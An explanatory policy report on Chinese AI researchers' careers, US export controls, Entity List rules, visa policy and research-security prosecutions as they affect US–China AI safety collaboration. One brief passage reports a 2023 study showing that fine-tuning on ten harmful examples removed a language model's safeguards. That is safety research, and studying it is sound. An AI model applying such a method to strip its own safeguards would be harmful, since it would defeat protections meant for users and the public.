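DeepSeek's staff show how far China can now train leading researchers at home. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution and Stanford's AI institute covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

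The share could range from 41%, if none of the other 85 authors had spent their careers in China, to 65%, if all of them had. The records also seem to include brief stays abroad. The Economist says that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree, whereas the Hoover update puts only ten of a "key team" of 31 in the all-Chinese group. "Core" and "key" may refer to different people, but the difference could also arise because a visiting post or an internship gives someone a foreign affiliation without a degree.

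The update also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, which it treats as a sign that American institutions fail to keep the people they train. The figure can't serve as a return rate because everyone in the sample had contributed to a Chinese company's papers, and people who took jobs at Google or Stanford instead mostly had no chance of being included. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people in the United States and finding out where they went.

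### Microsoft Research Asia

For much of the past three decades, Chinese graduates could also work for an American laboratory without leaving Beijing. He Kaiming joined Microsoft's research lab there after an undergraduate degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate in Hong Kong. With three colleagues, he published ResNet, a design that made it possible to train much deeper neural networks. Each block of layers in a ResNet computes a small correction and adds it to its input, so the signal does not fade as it passes through a hundred layers or more. According to 凤凰网, *Nature* found that the ResNet paper was the most cited of this century. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind.

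*We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion article in the Stanford Review, argues that almost all the influential AI papers from China before about 2021 came from Microsoft's lab, while Chinese universities mainly adapted American ideas. That is harsh on the universities, but the lab's importance is hard to dispute. Its former staff include Zhang Ya-Qin, who once ran it and later founded an AI institute at Tsinghua, and Tang Xiao'ou, the first director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhang also co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article on extreme risks and has signed IDAIS statements.

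As relations worsened, Microsoft kept the lab but restricted it. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had debated the lab's future for years and had barred its researchers from work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. Microsoft also set up a branch in Vancouver, where researchers from China could use OpenAI systems more freely. In May 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked hundreds of its cloud and AI staff in China to consider moving abroad. The Beijing lab stayed open and gained sister labs in Tokyo and Singapore. A group in the Beijing lab, under Xie Xing, studies how to measure the values that language models express, which is part of alignment.

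A US company's lab in China complicates any count of where researchers work. A researcher at Microsoft in Beijing would count as working for a US institution in a study that goes by the employer's headquarters, but not in one that goes by location.

### Safety researchers

The samples behind these studies contain few safety researchers. ETO found that safety made up about 2% of AI research. If safety researchers were equally common in the samples, Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 people would include about two. The Carnegie sample of 10,280 would include about 200, enough for a rough separate count if someone sorted the authors by paper topic.

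Until then, individual careers at least show which paths exist. In the West, Chinese-born researchers have worked on safety as professors, company managers and doctoral students:

- Dawn Song took a first degree at Tsinghua and is a professor at Berkeley who works on AI security. Song is also a co-author of the *Science* article.
- Lilian Weng studied at Peking University and led OpenAI's safety systems team until leaving the company in November 2024.
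- Qi Xiangyu took a first degree at Zhejiang University and a doctorate at Princeton. In 2023 Qi and six colleagues showed that a small amount of extra training can strip a language model of its safeguards. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, were enough for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

All seven authors of Qi's paper listed American institutions, so it is not a joint paper.

Several people who lead safety work in China spent years in the West:

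- Yang Yaodong, who runs the alignment group at Peking University, took a doctorate at University College London and taught at King's College London.
- Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade. Zhou argues that AI's safety should improve as fast as its capabilities.
- Andrew Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. Yao was born in Shanghai but took a first degree in Taiwan, so a study that goes by first degrees might not count this move as a return.

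These three went to China as experts in other areas of AI or computer science and became known for safety work there. They brought Western contacts and research habits, but Western safety teams did not lose experienced people through their moves. The careers of prominent researchers are a poor guide to what most people do, because news reports rarely cover a junior researcher who leaves a safety team in London for a job in Shenzhen.

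Safety researchers may return to China less often than other AI researchers. A strong job market draws people back, but most of the jobs are in building products, and independent safety groups there have very little money. But the number of Chinese safety groups has more than doubled since 2024, which gives specialists more places to apply. Without a separate count of safety researchers who return, it is unclear which effect is larger.

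### Suspicion inside companies

American AI companies depend heavily on Chinese-born staff. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to a memo described in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). The Economist examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher.

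The same companies worry about theft. Someone could copy a finished model's files, and an engineer could remember a training method and share it elsewhere. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had tightened staff vetting over the threat of Chinese espionage. In July 2025 it reported that OpenAI had limited which employees could see or discuss sensitive projects, and had sped up its security changes after DeepSeek's release that January. OpenAI believed that DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

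Rules like these can apply to everyone and still affect some people more than others. The Economist found that some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel they have to explain that they are not corporate spies. No public data seems to show how often Chinese-born staff at AI companies lose access to projects or miss out on jobs because of where they come from.

Anthropic has been the most outspoken of the large American developers about China. In September 2025 it stopped selling its services to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. It said that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, that its models might end up helping foreign armed forces, and that customers could use distillation to build competing models. The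 policy does not apply to employees.

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had studied at Tsinghua and Stanford, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that month after less than a year. Yao had trained models at Anthropic and did not work on safety research. In a blog post, Yao wrote that about 40% of the decision came from strong disagreement with the company's anti-China statements, including its description of China as an adversary. Yao did not explain the other reasons, and believed that most people at Anthropic also disagreed with that description.

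Two researchers surnamed Yao have the same name in English. One left Anthropic partly over its statements about China, and the other left OpenAI in 2025 and joined Tencent in China. A study like Sheehan and Zhuang's would count the one who joined Tencent as a departure and the other as having stayed.

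## US trade blacklists and export controls

American researchers may legally write an AI safety paper with a Chinese institute on the US Entity List, as long as everyone is free to publish the results and the Americans hand over no controlled hardware, software or know-how. Some American institutions still turn down such work.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the list and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most American goods, software and technology with civilian uses.

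### How a listing works

BIS first published the Entity List in 1997 to name organisations that might divert American goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Any member department can propose a name, and the committee must normally vote within 30 days. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses a vote can take the matter as far as the President. A listed organisation can ask the committee to remove it but can't appeal to the agency if the committee refuses.

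To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so, according to BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*. The organisation need not have broken export law or used American goods, and no court has to find wrongdoing. Sometimes the reason is outside the organisation's control, for example if its government keeps blocking American inspections.

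Once an organisation is on the Entity List, nobody may send it the items named in its entry without a licence. For the Chinese universities in Caltech's *Foreign Universities Sanctioned by the U.S. Government* (2024), the entry covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including an ordinary laptop. The licence exceptions that exporters can use elsewhere are almost never available, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually presumes that it will refuse an application.

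The restriction applies to items, so Americans may still meet a listed organisation's staff, buy from it and, in most cases, transfer money to it. But BIS treats "transactions of any nature" with it as a red flag that calls for extra checks. The Treasury's separate SDN list, which NeurIPS's organisers said they had meant to apply in March 2026, bars Americans from almost all business with anyone on it.

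### Chinese organisations on the list

These are the main listed organisations that do some AI safety research or take part in safety discussions:

| Organisation | Listed | Government's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang University | May 2001 | Work on rockets and drones |
| SenseTime | October 2019 | Part in the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | June 2020 | Seeking American technology for missile programmes |
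| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | December 2020 | Support for the Chinese military |
| Zhipu and related companies | January 2025 | Advancing military modernisation through AI research |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | March 2025 | Developing advanced AI for military use |

Some of these organisations are closely involved in international safety work, including BAAI through its conference. Zhipu, which develops the GLM language models, signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul eight months before the US blacklisted it.

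BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) accuses the Zhipu companies of helping the Chinese military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It doesn't identify a particular model or customer, so an outsider can't judge from it how much of Zhipu's work has military uses. Zhipu replied that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) expected the listing to hurt business confidence and cooperation abroad.

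Institutions can still publish joint papers after being listed. Harbin Institute of Technology had been on the list for about five years when its researchers published their 2025 paper with Microsoft on how language models refuse requests.

Tsinghua, Peking University and Fudan, which do much of China's AI safety research, are not among Caltech's January 2024 examples of blacklisted institutions, although Caltech warns that its list is incomplete. An American who works with an unlisted university still has to follow the general controls on exports to China, but these apply to far fewer items.

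### The suspended rule on affiliates

The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, names ten Zhipu companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS had to name each one because a listing does not automatically cover an organisation's subsidiaries. It does cover branches and internal divisions, since they are legally part of the organisation.

In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed organisations to any foreign company in which they hold a combined stake of at least 50%. If one listed company held 30% of a start-up and another held 20%, the start-up would face the same restrictions as its owners.

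BIS suspended the rule that November for one year as part of a trade truce with China. Just before the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. China simultaneously extended the suspension of its own measures against certain American companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also linked the American extension to the truce, so the rule's future probably depends more on trade talks than on what researchers do.

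If the Affiliates Rule returned, American institutions would have to investigate who owns their Chinese partners, because the government's combined screening list would no longer name every restricted company. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* draws this conclusion from BIS's guidance. The rule would matter most for start-ups and company laboratories, since public universities generally don't have shareholders.

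### Deemed exports and fundamental research

US law treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Letting the person look at an item or talking about it can be enough, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. The legal text in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* specifies that the rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs.

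For someone with several nationalities, BIS usually goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, according to its *Deemed exports*. American citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. A professor born in Shanghai who holds a green card can therefore see technology that a Chinese doctoral student in the same laboratory may need a licence to see.

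Most academic research never raises the problem because the regulations exclude fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics that meets two conditions:

- Researchers ordinarily publish the results and share them broadly.
- The researchers have not accepted restrictions on the work for commercial or national security reasons.

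A company that sponsors the research may still check a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delay publication to protect a patent.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. Confidential software that a company lends to a project remains controlled, even if the resulting paper is public. The exclusion also stops applying to any result that the researchers decide to keep restricted.

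That last condition can cause trouble for safety researchers, who sometimes withhold dangerous results. Suppose a team finds prompts that make chatbots give advice on building weapons, and publishes the finding without the prompts. If the unpublished prompts count as technology or software, they may be subject to export rules. The team could then need a licence to share them privately with a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List that wants to fix the problem, but would not need one to post them online for anyone to use.

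### An example: writing a safety paper with a listed institute

Suppose a university group in California and a Beijing institute on a US trade blacklist want to study how easily extra training can remove a language model's safeguards. The institute's listing covers every item subject to US export control regulations.

A university group in California can start a collaboration with researchers at a listed Chinese university by video call. They need no licence to talk about published papers or ideas for a project whose results they will publish. BIS states that companies may join research projects with listed universities if the work remains fundamental research, and the same exclusion applies to a university group. But if one of the Californians once worked at an AI company and knows an unpublished training method, explaining it on the call could be an unlicensed export, because the method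 belongs to the company and did not come from the joint project.

Researchers don't need a licence to write and publish the paper either. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) exempts material that authors send to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of open conferences intending to publish it, so the two groups can exchange drafts before publication.

Both groups can run the experiments on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The regulations do not cover published software and technology, so if the Californians train a new version, they can post it publicly and the institute can download it.

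Sending the institute an unreleased company model, however, would very likely require a licence, because the institute's entry covers every item subject to the regulations. That is still the case even though, in November 2026, BIS removed a special control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which it had created in January 2025 but never enforced. The rules are less clear if a visiting employee of the institute sees the weights in California. BIS had classified weights as technology, which would make this a deemed export. If weights are more like object code, it would not be one, and with the special control gone, no category in the rules specifically settles the question.

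The exclusion usually covers code that the groups write for the project, even before they publish it. It does not cover code that the Californians received from a company under a confidentiality agreement, and they would need a licence to put that code in a folder the institute can open.

Compliance offices may reasonably disagree about whether a licence is needed for code that the team could publish but does not plan to release. The regulation treats results as intended for publication to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them, which suggests that no licence is needed. But Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, lists an intention to publish and the absence of restrictions as separate conditions. A cautious group would write down a plan to release its code and then follow it.

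Paying someone from the institute is not an export in itself, but the work may involve one. The rules depend on the person's current position:

- A current employee of the institute faces the same licence requirements as the institute, so the Californians may need a licence before sharing controlled technology with them.
- A former employee can take the job, although BIS expects extra checks first.
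- A student at a listed university can do an internship. BIS does not treat students as part of their university, but the ordinary deemed-export rules still apply to them.

The Californians need a licence to send the institute restricted AI chips or almost any other American hardware. BIS doesn't prohibit selling a computer to an institute employee who is visiting the United States, but taking it home would require a licence. A seller who knows that the buyer plans to take it home without one may also be breaking the law.

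Letting the institute run experiments on a computer in California is easier to defend. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export either, if they could not download it or obtain its code. The Californians could therefore probably give the institute an account that runs experiments, but not one that lets it copy a company's confidential software. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that computing access might need a licence if the provider knew it would help train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

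### What the November 2026 chip rules changed

On 19 November 2026, the government tightened the rules on remote computing. A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies that are based in China (including Hong Kong) or whose ultimate parent is based there. The requirement also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips. One that already served them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

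According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far more than most academic safety experiments need. However, the rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, and a commercial provider might refuse a small Chinese customer rather than track its total.

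A second change affects other countries where Chinese and Western researchers could work together. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American-based company and the exporter files the necessary reports. A new safety laboratory in Singapore would therefore have to wait for its supplier to get a licence, even if the laboratory had no Chinese members.

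Lawyers disagree with BIS about what the law was before November. Wiley says that export controls did not previously stop data centres from giving Chinese users remote access. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal as "significant but contestable". The disagreement matters most to large data-centre companies, but this uncertainty also makes university lawyers less willing to approve small projects. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 2027 and could still change it.

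### The case for the controls and the main objection

The US government argues that China's military could use advanced AI to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats remote computing as a way around existing limits on chip sales. If a company can't buy a thousand chips but can rent them in Malaysia, the restriction achieves little. The same reasoning supports blacklisting a research institute, because an American supplier can't reliably ensure that a computer delivered to the institute's civilian laboratory never supports a military project.

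Critics object that institutions also avoid contact that the law allows. Berkeley Lab's *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities with Entities* supports this objection. Its checks cover visits, guest lectures and gifts as well as shipments of equipment. Even when a review finds no legal obstacle, managers must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the laboratory describes "declining these activities" as its general practice. The University of Georgia's *Export Control* requires the university's export office to vet every research collaboration with a listed institution and every visitor from one, but does not make refusal the default. The computer science professor who feared unwanted scrutiny also told The Wire China that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

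Defenders of the controls can reply that these are the institutions' own choices. The law explicitly protects fundamental research, and unsure institutions can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Careful checks also make sense when a mistake could bring criminal penalties and the institution can't see what its partner does with shared technology.

This is a good reason to check, but a weaker reason to refuse by default. BIS encourages excessive caution by attaching a red flag to every transaction, including those that involve no controlled item. A compliance officer gains little by approving a harmless joint paper, but may damage the whole university by approving an illegal transfer. Clearer official examples of permitted safety research would reduce this problem without giving a listed institute any more access to chips or confidential code. The legal texts don't show how much research this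 caution prevents.

### Britain, the European Union and Canada

Britain and the European Union control exports of sensitive goods and technology, but neither has a general equivalent of the Entity List that covers Chinese universities. They also lack a broad deemed-export rule, so a British professor can usually show controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in London without an export licence. There are exceptions related to weapons of mass destruction, and the colleague may have needed security clearance to get a visa.

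European export controls exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research". The research exemption is narrower than the American one in that it covers only research that mainly seeks new fundamental knowledge, whereas the American one depends largely on whether the researchers are free to publish. Work on a practical safety tool might therefore qualify for the American exemption but not the European one. This usually makes no difference, because most AI safety software is not on the European control lists.

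Canada keeps a list of foreign research organisations that includes many Chinese universities. Its federal funding agencies will not support a project in a sensitive field such as AI if any of the project's researchers are affiliated with a listed organisation. The list does not ban joint papers funded in other ways. BIS (2024) includes the list among the resources it recommends to American universities, so it may also influence whom they agree to work with.

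American law can apply in all these places too. A laboratory in Oxford or Montreal that wants to send confidential American software to a listed institute may need an American licence as well as any approval its own government requires.

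## US visas, research-security rules and prosecutions

The United States can refuse a Chinese AI researcher a student visa because of where they took their first degree. Those who get in face further rules when they graduate, change jobs or receive a federal grant. In 2026, courts struck down a four-year limit on student stays and a $100,000 fee for work visas, though the government could still bring back either. Prosecutors have proved at least one major theft of AI technology from an American company, but several of their best-known cases against professors failed.

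### Proclamation 10043

Trump (2020), in *Proclamation 10043*, barred some Chinese citizens from entering the country on F visas, which are for students, or J visas, which many visiting scholars use. The ban is still in force. It applies to people who meet all of these conditions:

- They plan to study or do research above undergraduate level.
- They receive money from an organisation in China that supports the country's "military-civil fusion strategy", or have ever worked, studied or done research there.
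- Their field could contribute to that strategy, which the proclamation defines as acquiring foreign technology and diverting it to military use.

Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, and officials can make exceptions in the national interest.

The condition about past links has no time limit and doesn't depend on what the person did at the organisation. Suppose someone graduated in computer science from Beihang University in 2016 and has since worked on making chatbots refuse dangerous requests. If the State Department counts Beihang as a supporter of military-civil fusion, the degree can be enough for a visa refusal.

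The department has not published a list of the organisations that count, and the government also keeps its list of exempt fields secret, though a State Department fact sheet names AI among the covered fields. Applicants mostly have to infer the policy from other people's refusals. 虎嗅网's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, names Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications among the universities whose students have been refused visas. All three are also on the Entity List.

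Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year, roughly a sixth to a quarter of those who would normally start American graduate programmes in science and engineering. Under the proclamation, the State Department must also consider revoking the visas of people already in the country, and it had revoked more than 1,000 by September 2020.

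The ban does not cover visas for short business trips. A Beihang researcher can still apply for a visa to attend a conference in San Diego, but would have much more trouble getting one to spend a year in a laboratory at Berkeley. The difference matters for joint research because a long visit gives two groups time to run experiments together.

The ban cannot explain most of the fall in Chinese enrolment. According to 虎嗅网, the number of Chinese undergraduates, who are exempt, fell by almost half between 2019–20 and 2025–26, from about 148,000 to 75,000, while the number of graduate students fell by only 17%, from about 137,000 to 114,000. The pandemic, the cost of American degrees and better universities at home probably all contributed. The ban would have its main effect at a few universities, and a sharp drop there might not show in the total for graduate students.

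### Screening and revocations

Applicants the proclamation does not cover can still face delays. If an applicant plans to work in a sensitive field, a consular officer can hold the application while other agencies check it, which may take weeks or months. In 2018 the State Department also began limiting some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation to one-year visas. A student with a one-year visa who goes home for a holiday may need a new visa, and a new security check, to return.

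In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields". Ambrose (2025) reported in *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students* that a department spokesperson declined to give examples of such fields. Rubio also promised closer scrutiny of all future visa applications from China. About 277,000 Chinese students were in the country at the time.

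But two weeks after Rubio's announcement, President Trump said Chinese students were welcome under a trade deal, and in August 2025 he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the number then enrolled. That month, the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas during the year, but this figure covered all nationalities, and about two-thirds of the cases involved people who had broken the law. There seems to be no published count of Chinese AI students who lost their visas because of the announcement.

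Chinese enrolment fell by 4% in the following academic year, to about 254,000, according to 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). Enrolment from India, which the announcement did not mention, fell by 6%. These totals show no sign of mass revocations of Chinese visas. A few hundred revocations would not be visible in them, but could matter a great deal in a field as small as AI safety.

### The four-year limit

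The United States has long admitted students and exchange visitors for "duration of status", so they can stay as long as they remain in their programme. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a rule to replace this with a fixed stay of up to four years. Most American doctorates take five years or more, so a typical doctoral student would have had to ask the government for more time to finish.

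Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, interviewed a Chinese student, identified only as Stephen, who was planning a doctorate in computer science in the United States. Stephen said the new rules left him facing a dilemma. A student in his position has to commit five years to a research group without knowing whether the government will let them finish. A student who chooses Singapore or Beijing instead may never form the working relationship with an American supervisor that often leads to joint papers.

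The rule would also have required students who needed more time to file an application, provide biometric data such as fingerprints and show that they still qualified, according to the National Law Review's *DHS Publishes Final Rule Replacing Duration of Status With Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). Graduates would have had 30 days to leave or change status instead of 60, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026). The rule was also meant to stop students from changing their academic concentration or taking a second degree at the same level, according to Gibson's *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas* (2026). People often come to AI safety from mathematics, physics or philosophy, so these limits could have affected the field more than most.

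DHS argued that fixed dates would let immigration officers check regularly for fraud and threats to national security. F. Dennis Saylor, a federal judge in Boston, found the security argument very weak. According to Harvard Magazine's *Court Blocks International Student Visa Rule* (2026), Saylor wrote that it rested on a few anecdotes about incidents that the rule would not have prevented. He also found that DHS had failed to consider alternatives that commenters on the draft had suggested.

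Saylor postponed the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect, and struck it down on 16 November. Duration of status therefore still applies. As of 18 November, it was not known whether DHS would appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026). Applicants like Stephen still spent two months expecting the limit to apply to them, and some may have made other plans.

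### Work visas and green cards

After graduating, foreign students can work in their field for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), or for up to three years if they studied science or engineering. In October 2026, DHS proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first OPT application and another $30,000 for an extension, according to 凤凰网. The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reported that, in a survey of 809 American institutions, 95% said students would probably consider other countries if the government limited OPT. Universities have a financial interest in the answer, but a university might understandably not pay $70,000 so that a new graduate could join a small safety non-profit.

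Employers usually hire foreign researchers for longer periods on H-1B visas. In September 2025, Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition. Immigration officials later exempted most petitions for people who were already in the country and switching from another visa. A safety group in California could therefore usually hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford without paying the fee, but would owe it if it recruited someone directly from Tsinghua.

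The fee has been in dispute ever since:

- In June 2026, a federal judge sided with 20 states that had sued and struck it down, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026).
- In July, an appeals court refused to keep the judge's decision on hold, according to the law firm Fredrikson.
- DHS proposed a similar fee of $103,265 through the ordinary process for making regulations, as Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) described.
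- In September, Trump renewed the original fee although the courts had blocked it, according to Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.
- A second judge, in California, also struck down the policies for collecting it, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

The judge in California objected that the agencies had skipped the required procedure. DHS's new proposal follows that procedure, so it might survive a challenge on those grounds.

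Permanent residence, or a green card, ends most of these problems. But US law limits how many green cards go to people born in any one country, and applicants born in mainland China have to queue. NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) lists whose turn had come in November 2026:

| Category | Born in mainland China | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|
| First preference (includes outstanding researchers) | Applied before August 2023 | No queue |
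| Second preference (includes people with advanced degrees) | Applied before October 2021 | Applied before April 2025 |

The government had reached Chinese applicants who had waited a little over three years in the first category and about five in the second. The dates barely moved in December, according to The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026). Applicants can usually renew an H-1B visa while they wait, so the queue rarely forces them to leave the country. But a researcher may need an employer's sponsorship for years, and during that time a company may need an export licence to show that person some of its technology.

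A 2024 US law bars Chinese citizens from working at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories without a waiver, and a group of Republican senators wanted to extend it to all 17 Energy Department laboratories, according to Ambrose.

### Rules for researchers with federal grants

Anyone who applies to lead a federally funded research project, whatever their nationality, must give the government a list of the source, type and amount of all their current and expected research support, certify that it is complete and update it when asked. Congress made this disclosure a general requirement in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The applicant's university must certify that it has told them about the requirement.

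Agencies also require researchers to disclose every academic post, including unpaid and honorary ones. A professor in California with a part-time title in Shanghai must report it. A laboratory may also have to report a visiting student who works on the project if a Chinese scholarship covers the student's living costs. These rules don't make foreign ties illegal, but a researcher who fails to disclose one can lose the grant or be prosecuted.

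The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further and barred some people from funding. Project leaders must certify, when they apply and every year afterwards, that they don't belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". China has used such programmes to attract scientists from abroad. To count as malign, a programme must offer something of value in return for accepting harmful or suspicious conditions, such as handing over intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from an American employer. It must also have a sponsor in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or appear on a US government list.

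The same act protects researchers' ability to publish uncontrolled information, speak at international conferences and take part in open exchanges, unless an institution or programme on the Pentagon's list of problematic foreign organisations funds or runs the activity. An American who writes a safety paper with colleagues at an unlisted Chinese university does not break the rule by doing so.

Universities must tell the Education Department about foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more, and the National Science Foundation about those worth $50,000 or more from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In 2024 the White House issued guidelines telling federal agencies to require a certified research-security programme at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. The programme has to cover cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training.

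Defence funding has tighter limits. The authorisation act for 2025 restricts Pentagon funding for fundamental research that American universities do with institutions on the Pentagon's list. In September 2025 the House of Representatives passed a much broader proposal, the SAFE Research Act, which could have denied federal science funding to people who had worked with any of a wide range of Chinese institutions in the previous five years. It could therefore have penalised people for joint papers that broke no rule when they wrote them. More than 700 academics signed a letter against the proposal, and Congress left it out of the final defence act that December.

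### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Many of its academic cases instead concerned what professors had left out of grant applications.

The department never published a full list of cases, so MIT Technology Review built its own from court records and press releases. By December 2021 it had found 77 cases against 148 people, of whom:

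- 130, or 88%, were of Chinese heritage.
- 40, or 27%, had pleaded guilty or been convicted.

Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 were about research integrity, and most of those accused academics of hiding ties to China. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were abroad or still awaiting trial, so the other 73% were not necessarily innocent.

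Three of the four best-known academic cases ended without a lasting conviction. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2022, after learning that he had not been required to disclose the ties they had accused him of hiding. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but the trial judge threw out three of the four counts and an appeals court reversed the last one in 2024. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted of lying about payments from China and of tax offences. Prosecutors did not charge any of the four with spying or stealing secrets.

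The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias, though he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of prejudice.

Some lawyers believe that the campaign has returned. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defends researchers, as seeing a "large uptick" in investigations. Some of his clients had their homes searched or were stopped at the border. Most of the investigations had not led to charges, so they would not appear in court records. Because Fisher's clients are people who needed a defence lawyer, his experience is a poor basis for estimating how common such investigations are.

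The recent prosecutions that drew the most attention involved biological material. A researcher at the University of Michigan pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling a fungus that damages crops, and a month later prosecutors charged a researcher at Indiana University over *E. coli* material. AI safety researchers rarely carry anything comparable, but border officers can question them and search their laptops. Seth's article also reports that Wang Danhao, a semiconductor researcher at Michigan, died in March 2026, shortly after federal officers had questioned him. The timing alone does not show that the questioning caused his death.

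### The security case

Proclamation 10043 is based on the claim that China uses some graduate students and researchers to collect American technology. Jim Risch, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, has argued that even an unwilling student may have to cooperate because the Chinese government can threaten relatives at home. Maria Zuber of MIT, who co-chaired a forum on research security that Congress created, agreed that this was possible. But she knew of no evidence that such pressure had caused a significant loss of scientific information, according to Ambrose.

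Zuber does support narrower limits. MIT won't take postdoctoral researchers from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with close military ties that includes Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology.

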